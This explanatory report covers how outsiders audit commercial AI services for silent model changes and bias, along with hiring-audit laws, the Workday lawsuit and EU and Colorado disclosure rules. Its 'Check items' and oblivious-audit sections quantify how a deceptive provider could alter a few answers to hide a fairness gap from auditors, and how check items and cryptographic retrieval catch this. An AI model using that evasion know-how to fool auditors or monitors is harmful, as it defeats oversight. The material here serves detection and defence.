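*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for whether a model has changed. The test sends the model the single letter "x" and records the probabilities the model assigns to the next token (a word or piece of a word). These probabilities vary slightly between requests even when the model stays the same, so the test compares their averages from two periods. It then repeatedly shuffles the records between the periods to see how often chance alone produces as large a difference.

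Only 23% of the endpoints reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities. An endpoint is one model as served by one provider. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs only the text of the answer. The test relies on finding short prompts for which two first words are almost equally likely. Even with its randomness setting at the minimum, the model sometimes gives one word and sometimes the other. A small change to the model tends to make it give the same word every time.

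Suppose a model splits evenly between two words on each of five prompts, and the auditor sends each prompt three times. If the model hasn't changed, each prompt has a one in four chance of producing the same word all three times. The chance that all five do so is about one in a thousand, so fifteen short queries are enough to give a fairly reliable warning that the model has changed.

An auditor can also compare a service with a published model. Several companies sell access to Meta's open-weight Llama models. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected answers to the same prompts from the original models and from these companies. Their test counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, averages this over many pairs, and calculates

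difference = agreement within the original's answers + agreement within the service's answers − 2 × agreement between the two

If two answers from the same source agree at 12 positions on average, but an answer from the original and one from the service agree at only 9, the difference is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. It would be close to zero if both sources ran the same model.

| Test | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
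| Token probabilities | 37 suspected changes at 189 endpoints, each tracked for part of a period of over four months | $0.14 per endpoint a year for hourly checks, at GPT-4.1's prices |
| Near-ties between two words | 8 of 53 endpoints changed in 23 days | $0.52 per endpoint a year for hourly checks, at those endpoints' average prices |
| Comparison with the original | 11 of 31 Llama endpoints differed in summer 2024 | Under $1 per test |

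The 37 changes are unconfirmed. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius, told the researchers they could not share details, while xAI and Fireworks did not reply. One of the eight changes in the second row matches a public notice from Together AI, which had begun sending requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, so publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee that a company hosting it will keep it the same. The test found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, although the average rate across all providers would imply about six.

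These tests can detect changes as small as a single step of extra training or a switch of hardware, but they don't measure fairness, and many such changes probably leave the gaps between groups as they were. A test that detects no change doesn't prove that the service is the same, because an update may affect only inputs that the test doesn't use.

Some customers also buy access from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that one reseller's answers, sold as coming from GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini, differed statistically from those of OpenAI's own service. That reseller's customers would learn little from an audit of the official service.

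### Fixed versions, notices and closures

A customer can avoid some changes by requesting a dated version of a model, such as OpenAI's gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07. The general name, gpt-5-mini, lets OpenAI choose the version. But dated versions do not last. *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes a notice that gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 will shut down on December 10, 2026, sixteen months after its date. The customer who wrote the post was using that version in a live product and couldn't tell whether the general name would keep working.

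When OpenAI retires a model, it emails affected customers and lists the retirement in its documentation. On June 2, 2026, it gave developers six months' notice that it would remove several image models. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, a third-party guide, lists shorter minimum notice periods of three months for chat variants and two weeks for previews.

Microsoft may move customers to a new model automatically. According to *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a third-party tracker, Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades of standard GPT-4o deployments to start on March 9, 2026, about three weeks before retiring them. A customer who did nothing would then be using a model that no audit of GPT-4o covered.

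Auditors can make their findings easier to check by reporting the exact version they tested and the test dates. Pozzobon and colleagues also recommend that the maintainers of rankings like HELM keep a fixed control set of texts and score it again whenever they add a model. If the control scores have changed, the old results need rescoring. An auditor of a moderation service could do the same with a few hundred sentences.

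None of this helps once a provider withdraws a service. Jigsaw is not directly helping Perspective's customers move to another one. The penalty that auditors measured for the word "gay" in 2024 may not exist in a replacement such as Discourse's AI plugin, but it is a reason to test that word first. The measurement also remains evidence of how Perspective treated people at the time, which could matter to someone disputing an old decision.

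### Check items

A provider that recognises an audit could answer the auditor's queries differently from its customers'. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate that altering two answers can hide a one-percentage-point gap between two groups in an audit with 200 inputs from each. Each answer moves one group's rate by half a point.

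One defence is to include check items, inputs for which the auditor already knows the service's true answer. If the provider alters m of n answers, and a fraction q of the auditor's k check items go unrecognised, then

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

A provider that alters only a few answers is hard to catch with check items. If the auditor uses 50 check items and the provider recognises none of them, the chance of catching it is 22% if it alters 2 of 400 answers and over 99% if it alters 40. If the provider recognises a fifth of the check items, the chances are 18% and 98%. For a 95% chance of catching a provider that alters two answers, the auditor would need to know the true answers to about 310 of the 400 inputs.

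The true answer here is the one ordinary customers get, even if it is wrong. Godinot and colleagues suggest getting it from the provider's public API or from people paid to label the inputs. The public API seems much safer. The models they trained on the COMPAS data were wrong about a third of the time, so an honest provider's answers would often disagree with correct labels. The auditor should also collect the public answers close to the audit date, because an ordinary update in between could look like cheating.

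The experiments on the value of access found that seeing a model's scores or internal layers also makes altered answers easier to detect. Auditors can also send queries that look like ordinary traffic. The pooled audits that Biswas and colleagues propose depend on the assumption that a provider cannot distinguish the auditors' private records from other users' inputs.

### Hiding which answers count

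Godinot and colleagues' main proposal is an oblivious audit, in which the provider doesn't learn which of its answers the auditor will use.

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large pool of inputs.
2. The provider runs its model on the whole pool. It sends the auditor a digest, a short code that would no longer match if the provider later changed an answer.
3. The auditor draws a random sample from the pool and retrieves only those answers, using a cryptographic method called private information retrieval.
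4. The auditor calculates the gap between groups and compares the check items with their known answers.

In the third step, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 at the position of the answer it wants and a 0 everywhere else. The provider multiplies its stored answers by this list without decrypting it and returns the encrypted result. The zeros cancel the other answers, and only the auditor can decrypt what remains. The auditor therefore learns no more about the model than in an ordinary audit of the same size.

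Godinot and colleagues tested the idea on data about credit card defaults, reoffending and hate speech, with pools twice as large as the samples. They calculated how many answers a provider would alter to hide half of its gap, and put these numbers into the detection formula. The chances of detection below, for 50 check items, are therefore calculated rather than observed.

| Data and groups | Altered in an ordinary audit | Altered in an oblivious audit | Chance of detection, ordinary | Chance of detection, oblivious |
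|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 20 of 1,389 | 79 of 2,778 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card defaults, gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The share of altered answers roughly doubles because a provider that can't see the sample has to allow for an unlucky draw. In these calculations, the provider removes the whole gap across the pool instead of half. A much bigger pool would not improve detection further, because the formula depends on the share of answers altered, not their number. The figures assume a cautious provider, and one that accepted a higher risk of failing would be harder to catch. In the hate speech data, the gap was under one percentage point and the smaller group made up only 8% of the pool, so neither kind of audit would catch much.

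The cryptography takes little computing time. Retrieving one answer took about a millisecond from a database with room for a million yes-or-no answers, and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gigabyte one. The provider also has to run its model on the whole pool, which would cost about $15 for the largest pool in the table at Microsoft's price for moderation.

Getting the provider to take part may be a bigger obstacle, and Godinot and colleagues assume a regulator that can require it. The retrieval step also cannot show that the answers in the pool came from the model customers use, which only the check items test.

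### Cryptographic proofs of fairness

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. A provider could use one to prove that its model meets a fairness limit while keeping the model secret.

*FairProof* (2024) describes a system that gives each person a certificate about how fairly the model treats cases similar to their own. Producing one took about 1.17 minutes on the German Credit data. The method in *FairZK* (2025) covers a whole model, using its parameters and summary information about its inputs. It took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters. Neither method measures the gap between groups among the people whose data the service has processed.

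*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) presents a proof for checking that the audited model is the one customers use. Before launch, the provider commits to a model by giving the auditor a coded record that ties it to that model without revealing the model. It then proves that the model's fairness gap on a test dataset is below a public limit.

While the service runs, the sender of each query and the provider each sign their part of the exchange. The sender also gives the auditor a hash, a short code that conceals the exchange but can be used to detect changes to it. Later, the provider proves that the gap across all the recorded queries is below the limit. For a random sample of queries from each group, it also proves that the committed model produced each answer and that each record matches its hash.

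If cheating has changed the reported gap by ε, and the auditor checks ν queries from each group, then

chance of detection ≥ 1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

With 3,800 queries from each group, a provider that understated its gap by one percentage point would have at most a 5 in a billion chance of escaping. For a quarter of a point, the chance would be at most 0.9%. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the number of queries the service receives. (One sentence in the paper gives the 5-in-a-billion figure for 1,000 queries per group, but the formula gives 0.7%.)

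Each signed exchange took about a quarter of a second. For logistic regression, a simple kind of model, the final audit took about 83 minutes on a laptop. Franzese and colleagues estimate that a neural network with 42.5 million parameters would take 9.7 seconds per query. A language model with 8 billion parameters is nearly 200 times larger, so the method is much closer to being practical for credit scoring than for language models.

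The proof also requires senders to sign their queries and pass hashes to the auditor. Each query must state the group of the person it concerns, which a newspaper usually doesn't know about its commenters. Franzese and colleagues assume that senders state this truthfully, that nobody invents senders, and that the provider, senders and auditor do not collude. Their standard version also gives each group its own threshold, which would conflict with the US limits on using race in lending decisions.

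For many AI services, the customer would also have to take part. If a newspaper hides comments that score 0.8 or above, a proof about the provider's own yes-or-no decisions does not cover which comments the newspaper hides. The provider would also need a new proof for each new version of the model. This is extra work, but a provider that quietly replaced the certified model would risk failing the next audit.

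## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

Most of these checks work only if the provider or the customer takes part, which a law can require. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software.

### What employers must do

An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job based in New York City unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. This duty falls on the employer, even though the software's provider usually built the tool. The provider may arrange an audit but doesn't have to, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of questions and answers from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The auditor must not have helped build or sell the tool, and must not work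 for the employer or provider or have a financial interest in either. The city doesn't approve or list auditors.

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this phrase to cases where an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers that rent the same software can therefore have different duties. For example, an employer needs an audit if it gives the software's score 60% of the weight, but not if it weighs the score and a recruiter's rating equally.

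Before using the tool, the employer must publish the audit's date, the source of its data, and the number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio for each group. It must also say how many people the audit left out because their race or sex was unknown. It must give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law doesn't require employers to act on a bad result, though other discrimination laws still apply.

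### The impact ratio

The audit compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

In one of the city's examples, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 black applicants (43.6%), so the impact ratio for black applicants is 0.84. The demographic parity gap is 8 percentage points. Selection rates of 10% and 2% have the same gap but a ratio of only 0.2, so the two measures can rank employers differently.

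A ratio below 0.8 fails the four-fifths rule, which US agencies use as a rule of thumb. Failing it can prompt an investigation but doesn't settle whether an employer broke the law. Local Law 144 uses the ratio but sets no minimum. The four-fifths rule doesn't apply in Europe, because it is guidance for enforcing American law. The test under EU and UK law is whether a practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage and whether the employer can justify it, so a ratio of 0.85 doesn't guarantee that the practice is lawful there.

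The ratio is unstable for small groups. Another of the city's examples has 168 applicants, including four men classed as Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. Three of the four score above the median, which gives the group a ratio of 1.00. If only two did, the ratio would be 0.67. An auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but these four men make up 2.4%.

When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the audit replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the score distribution. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 18 of them are men,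 it interviews 18% of the men and 2% of the women, a ratio of 0.11.

### Whose records the auditor uses

An audit must normally use historical data, meaning records of the tool's use on real candidates. The employer's own history of using the tool determines what else it may rely on.

| Employer's situation | Own records | Records pooled from several employers | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has never used the tool | None exist | Allowed | Allowed |
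| Has used it, but has too few records | Not enough alone | Allowed if the employer adds its own | Allowed |
| Has enough records | Allowed | Allowed if the employer adds its own | Not allowed |

The city lets the auditor decide how many records are enough. It also sets no standards for test data, beyond requiring the employer to explain where the data came from and why the audit used it.

Pooling can hide one employer's results behind another's. Suppose two employers rent the same tool and give their records to the same auditor.

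| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First employer | 400 of 800 (50%) | 440 of 800 (55%) | 0.91 |
| Second employer | 100 of 200 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Both together | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1.00 |

The second employer can publish a perfect ratio of 1.0 even though it selects women at three-fifths the rate of men. This follows the rules because the employer contributed its records. The employers don't have to fill similar jobs, so one could be hiring warehouse staff and the other accountants.

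Pooling is useful because small employers have too few applicants for a useful audit. If the second employer had 20 male and 20 female applicants instead of 200 of each, its 20-point gap would have a margin of error of about 30 points. With 200 of each, the margin is about 9 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance and pooling only hides it. An auditor could avoid this by publishing each employer's figures next to the pooled ones.

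### Why so few employers posted audits

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for audits as a job seeker might. In October and November 2023, they searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. In the final count, 18 employers (5%) had posted audit reports and 13 (3%) had posted notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

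Nobody knows how many of these employers used a tool that the law covers, so the 5% isn't a compliance rate. Some may have used no such tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Employers may also have been unaware of the law, been waiting for an auditor, put the report where the students couldn't find it, or paid for an audit and kept the results private. Outsiders can therefore confirm compliance but not noncompliance, an uncertainty that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

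Employers' replies suggest that discretion matters a lot. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them, two supplied audits that the search had missed, and one said it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reports that some employers avoided the tools altogether because of the law. An employer that avoids the tools complies with the law even though it posts no audit.

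In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. Posting a low ratio could help someone sue, and a lawsuit may cost more than the maximum penalty for not posting, which would be about $547,500 a year. The interviews don't show how common such withholding is.

Most employers in the sample hire Cornell graduates, so the 5% may not hold for restaurants or warehouses, for example. The researchers drew the sample from a list to which they had added employers whose audits they had already found in a pilot study, which would tend to raise the figure.

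### What 116 audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. The city keeps no central archive, and some employers erased old audits by posting new ones at the same web address.

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the type of data was unclear in the rest. One auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and another report's test data gave every group the same selection rate, so neither audit could show how the tool treated applicants.

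Readers of a historical audit often couldn't tell how many records came from the employer that posted it. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on HireVue tools that contained identical results, and Gerchick and colleagues think these probably came from the same underlying analyses. The rules on pooling may well allow this, but an applicant to JetBlue can't use the report to learn how JetBlue's own applicants fared.

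In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The earlier study measured the share of ratios rather than audits, and found that nine of 386 (2.3%) were that low. Even a small share of low ratios can affect many audits, because an audit that leaves out no group has 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and fourteen for combinations). If 2.3% of ratios were below 0.8 and these were scattered at random, about four in ten such audits would contain at least one. None of the low ratios in the 116 audits came from comparing men with women overall.

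Missing demographic data is a bigger problem than the choice of cutoff. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered those whose details were known. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group:

lowest possible rate = selected / (applicants + unknown)

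highest possible rate = (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown)

The city's example leaves out 250 people whose race or sex is unknown. If they were all black and the tool selected none of them, the selection rate for black applicants would fall to 170 of 640, and the impact ratio for black applicants would be 0.51 instead of 0.84. If the tool selected all 250, the ratio would be 1.27.

With this method, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. The city doesn't let auditors infer applicants' race, so employers that want more reliable ratios have to persuade more applicants to state their race.

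Some companies drew sweeping conclusions from their audits. One provider wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group.

### Enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective". The city's department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a post on a technology vendor's blog. The difference suggests that the department was overlooking problems in records it could already see.

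The department received only two complaints in those two years. This is a poor measure of how many employers broke the law, because applicants often don't know that software has scored them. The department also asks complainants for the tool's name and type, which may be known only to the employer. According to a summary of the Comptroller's findings reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI.

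DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to improve its enforcement. DCI sells these bias audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement. More inspections could uncover missing audits and unlawful test data, but they wouldn't reveal the second employer's 0.6, because the rules allow an audit to report the pooled 1.0 instead.

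### When several companies supply the parts

Hiring software often combines parts from several companies. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes a parser that extracts facts from each résumé, a ranking model that scores those facts, and an employer's cutoff. The three together may discriminate even if each seems unbiased alone. The paper gives no figures, but an invented case shows how this can happen.

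Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, all equally qualified. The parser makes one mistake in each of 30 résumés from each group, so its provider reports equal error rates. But the mistakes in the men's résumés are in their hobbies, while those in the women's are in job dates around a career break, so each of those 30 women is credited with a year less experience than she has. The ranking model's provider tests it on résumés that people have read correctly, and half of each group scores at least 80. The employer interviews everyone who scores at least 80.

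| What is measured | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Parser: résumés with a mistake | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Ranking model: scores of 80 or more on correctly read résumés | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Whole system: applicants interviewed | 50 of 100 | 35 of 100 |

Fifteen of the women with the wrong dates would otherwise have scored between 80 and 89, but the missing year lowers each of their scores by ten points. The impact ratio for the whole system is 0.7, although each provider's test found no difference and the employer applied the same cutoff to everyone.

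New York's rules could easily miss this. They exempt tools that only convert a résumé from a PDF into text, so a simple parser may need no audit. For a ranking model, they have auditors compare how often each group scores above the median, which may be far from the employer's cutoff. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules also don't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole decision process. An audit of the employer's actual interview decisions would find the 0.7, but one that fed test résumés straight into the ranking model would report 1.0.

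Even after an audit finds the gap, the employer, who is legally responsible, can't change the parser, and the parser's provider doesn't know the cutoff. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend testing the parts both separately and together, and recording the software version, cutoff and any human override for every decision. They base this on a review of research and laws, which doesn't show how often such failures happen. The city's rule requires historical data when there is enough, though Sharma and Molamohammadi say the city leaves open whether to use real or synthetic applicants.

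### Mobley v. Workday

A federal lawsuit in California is testing whether applicants can get this kind of evidence from a provider. Derek Mobley says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and that every employer turned him down. He and three other named applicants allege discrimination by race, age, disability and sex. The court has not decided whether the software discriminates.

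In July 2024, the court allowed the applicants to sue Workday as an agent of the employers. Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* how the judge distinguished Workday's tools from a spreadsheet. An employer that sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet has made the decision itself. The applicants say Workday's software took part in the decision by rejecting some people and recommending others. So the case covers what Workday's AI does, but not screening on criteria an employer chose.

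In May 2025, the court let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim against Workday as a group, and more than 15,000 have joined. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to reject a wider class action. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the hearing is set for March 9, 2027.

The applicants have obtained much less evidence than they asked for.

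| Evidence | Outcome so far |
|---|---|
| Which employers turned on the AI features | Workday had to prepare a list |
| Employers' applicant records | Refused in May 2026, and again in July |
| Workday's bias tests of one feature, Candidate Skills Match | Refused in May 2026 |

HR Dive reported in August 2025 that the list was to go to an outside administrator and cover three features. One is Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in a résumé with those in a job advertisement. The applicant records are on Workday's servers, but in password-protected accounts that belong to its customers. Workday's contracts bar it from freely opening these accounts, and the court ruled that it neither controls nor possesses the records. The bias tests are confidential because Workday's lawyers selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in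 *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

Workday now argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. It adds that the data the applicants obtained doesn't include age, so their expert did not analyse it. New York's published audits would not provide age data either, since they cover only race, ethnicity and sex.

Workday also says that people who joined the case report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on an AI feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features make no difference, because people who join a lawsuit about being rejected will mostly report rejections, whatever software the employer used. It would be more useful to compare the rejection rates of older and younger applicants at the same employer before and after it turned a feature on. The records for this are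 in the employers' accounts, so the applicants would probably have to seek them from each employer separately.

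## Laws and proposals for giving auditors the missing context

The applicants suing Workday had to ask a court for employers' records and Workday's bias tests, and the court has so far refused both requests. A law can make companies hand over such information without a lawsuit. The EU's AI Act and a new Colorado law will require some of this disclosure, but most of the information will go to customers, regulators or affected people rather than to outside auditors.

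Neither law would have given auditors much help with the moderation services they have tested most. The AI Act doesn't list comment moderation among its high-risk uses, and Colorado's law explicitly excludes it.

### What EU law makes providers hand over

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets its main requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or judge whether people can repay a loan. Providers of these systems must examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them. An early draft required the data to be complete and free of errors. Raman and colleagues note that the final version requires this only "to the best extent possible", which they see as accepting that bias depends on context.

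The data must also suit the people and setting the provider intends the system for. For example, a company that sells software for hiring warehouse workers across Europe could not test it only on American office workers. But the provider has to consider only the uses it intends, not each customer's actual applicants.

The Act also covers general-purpose models, including the language models that many companies build on.

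| Information | From | To | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well a high-risk system works for particular groups, where appropriate | Its provider | Customers | December 2, 2027 |
| How the provider obtained, labelled and cleaned a high-risk system's data | Its provider | Regulators | December 2, 2027 |
| Type and origin of a general-purpose model's data, and how the provider filtered it | The model's provider | Companies that build on the model | August 2, 2025 |
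| Summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model | The model's provider | Everyone | August 2, 2025 |

Only the information in the last row is directly available to an outside auditor. An auditor can learn from a summary of the main data sources that a public test set was probably in the training data, but the summary doesn't have to include the number of toxic and harmless examples about each group. Regulators can learn more by asking a general-purpose model's provider how it looked for biases in its data. The Act doesn't give companies that build on the model a right to that information.

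The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

A provider that puts a system on the market before the rules apply can generally keep selling it without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Commercial services change often, so many may lose this exemption quickly, but an auditor would need a service's version history to tell whether it has lost the exemption.

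Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can request a high-risk system's documentation through the national authority that supervises it. An outside auditor who finds a suspicious gap might therefore do best to report it to one of these bodies. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most of the products that other companies build on them, so an investigation into a hiring product could need documents from both the Commission and a national authority.

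### When a customer becomes the provider

Under the AI Act, a customer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a ten-person recruitment agency that instructs a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants has probably become the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has never seen the model's training data.

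Lewicki and colleagues objected to a similar rule in the 2021 draft of the Act. They argued that it gave customers "impossible compliance tasks", because customers lack the necessary information, may lack the expertise to use it, and can't change the underlying model. They also thought the draft ignored how AI services are sold, with one provider supplying many customers who each face different risks.

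The final Act does the most to address the lack of information. The original provider must cooperate with the new provider and give it the information and technical access that the new provider can reasonably expect. A company that supplies part of a high-risk system must agree in writing on what information and help it will give. The agency in the example should also receive the general-purpose model's documentation.

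But the original provider doesn't have to hand over its documents if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Trade secrets also remain protected. If the chatbot's terms forbid ranking applicants, the agency could have a provider's duties but only the documentation that every customer gets. Arguably, the agency should have chosen a product meant for hiring.

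The Act does less about customers' lack of expertise and control. If the agency finds that the chatbot ranks women lower, it can rewrite the chatbot's instructions or switch to another model, but it can't make the provider retrain the current one. Lewicki and colleagues' objection therefore still applies to small customers, even though these customers now have a better claim to information.

### Using sensitive data to look for bias

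EU privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, which makes it harder to find out whether a service treats groups defined by these traits fairly. Data on sex and age don't get this special protection. The AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use specially protected data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendments extended this permission to customers that use high-risk systems, and to providers and customers of other AI systems. The EU explained that customers' actions can also cause bias.

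The permission already applies, but a company may use the data only if synthetic, anonymised or other data would not be enough. The company must limit who can see the data, record why it needed the data, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The EU's data protection bodies recommended in January 2026 that such use remain "strictly necessary", according to the National Law Review, and the final text includes that requirement.

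This could fill one of the largest gaps in fairness audits. A bank could ask loan applicants for their ethnicity, instead of guessing it from names and addresses, and compare its error rates across groups. But the extended permission doesn't require customers to look for bias, and a bank that expects to find it may choose not to look.

The rules also forbid the company from giving other parties access to the data, so an outside auditor probably couldn't receive each applicant's ethnicity alongside the bank's decision. The bank could run the auditor's calculations itself and hand over only the totals, but the auditor would have to trust the bank to do this honestly or ask for a cryptographic proof. The ban would also make it hard to follow the same applicants across several lenders and find the mistakes that a shared model causes.

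### What Colorado's law will disclose

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the replacement drops the earlier law's duty of reasonable care, impact assessments and risk management programmes. IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher, explains that the old law would also have made providers tell customers about known or foreseeable risks of discrimination.

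Colorado's new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but a pending legal challenge by xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law covers decisions about jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care and essential public services if an AI output plays more than a trivial part. It would therefore cover an employer that weighs a software score equally with a recruiter's rating, whereas New York City's audit law would not.

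The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* sets out who must tell whom what.

| From | To | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Customer | Intended uses, known harmful uses and limitations, categories of training data, and instructions for monitoring and human review |
| Provider | Customer | Notice of important updates, including changes to the model or its default settings |
| Customer | Affected person, before the tool influences a decision | That the customer uses such a tool |
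| Customer | Affected person, within 30 days of a bad outcome | The decision, the tool's part in it, and how to request more details |

The update notices may be the most useful part for auditors, because a customer that knows when its model changed can tell whether an old audit still applies. Perspective's customers couldn't do this. Providers also have to keep version identifiers and change logs for at least three years.

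Rejected applicants can ask for the tool's name, version, and provider, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. An auditor could collect these details from many applicants and work out which employers use the same version.

An auditor couldn't tell from any of this whether the tool treats groups differently. The law doesn't require a bias test, selection rates by group, or the customer's threshold. A provider could describe its training data in categories as broad as "résumés and public web text". Providers and customers may also withhold trade secrets, though they have to disclose when they do.

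The law gives both sides a financial reason to keep better evidence. If a court finds illegal discrimination, it must divide the fault between provider and customer, and neither can use a contract to pass on its share of the liability. In the earlier example of a résumé parser that misread women's job dates, the employer would want records showing that the mistake came from the parser. The parser's provider could be liable only if it had intended or agreed to that kind of use.

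Enforcement may be weak. Only the state attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties, and until 2030 companies usually get 60 days to correct a violation before facing enforcement. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the work would need two-fifths of a full-time job. New York City's experience suggests that enforcement like this won't uncover many missing notices.

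Businesses object that they have too little time to prepare. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months after the state publishes its final rules. The state has said only that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw also complains that the state has not estimated what its rules will cost.

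Colorado does not exempt small firms. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*, California's rules start on the same day but cover only businesses that have about $28 million in annual revenue, process data on at least 100,000 people or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing data. California requires a fuller notice before the decision and an explanation of how the tool produced its output. These requirements apply only where the tool substantially replaces human judgment, so they exclude most tools that merely advise a recruiter.

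### Naming customers and describing uses

Raman and colleagues would go further than either law by requiring providers of general-purpose models to disclose their customers. This would help auditors find the deployment settings they need to test. It would also show where many organisations rely on one model, which could make the same mistake about a person applying for a job, a loan and a flat. Without this disclosure, a provider and its customers can each blame the other for a discriminatory result.

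The main drawback of disclosure is the loss of confidentiality, since competitors could use a customer list to poach business. Raman and colleagues suggest that a regulator or certification body could hold the sensitive details. They see little risk to consumers, though a list of clinics or shelters that use a service might reveal more than a list of banks.

A 2020 order told US federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, but the agencies have struggled to do so, and Raman and colleagues expect practical and legal problems in extending the idea to private companies. The EU is setting up a public database of high-risk AI systems. Public bodies will have to register their use of these systems, but private employers generally won't.

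Under the proposal, customers would disclose, among other things, what they use the model for and whether they have modified it. Auditors could then choose tests that match the use.

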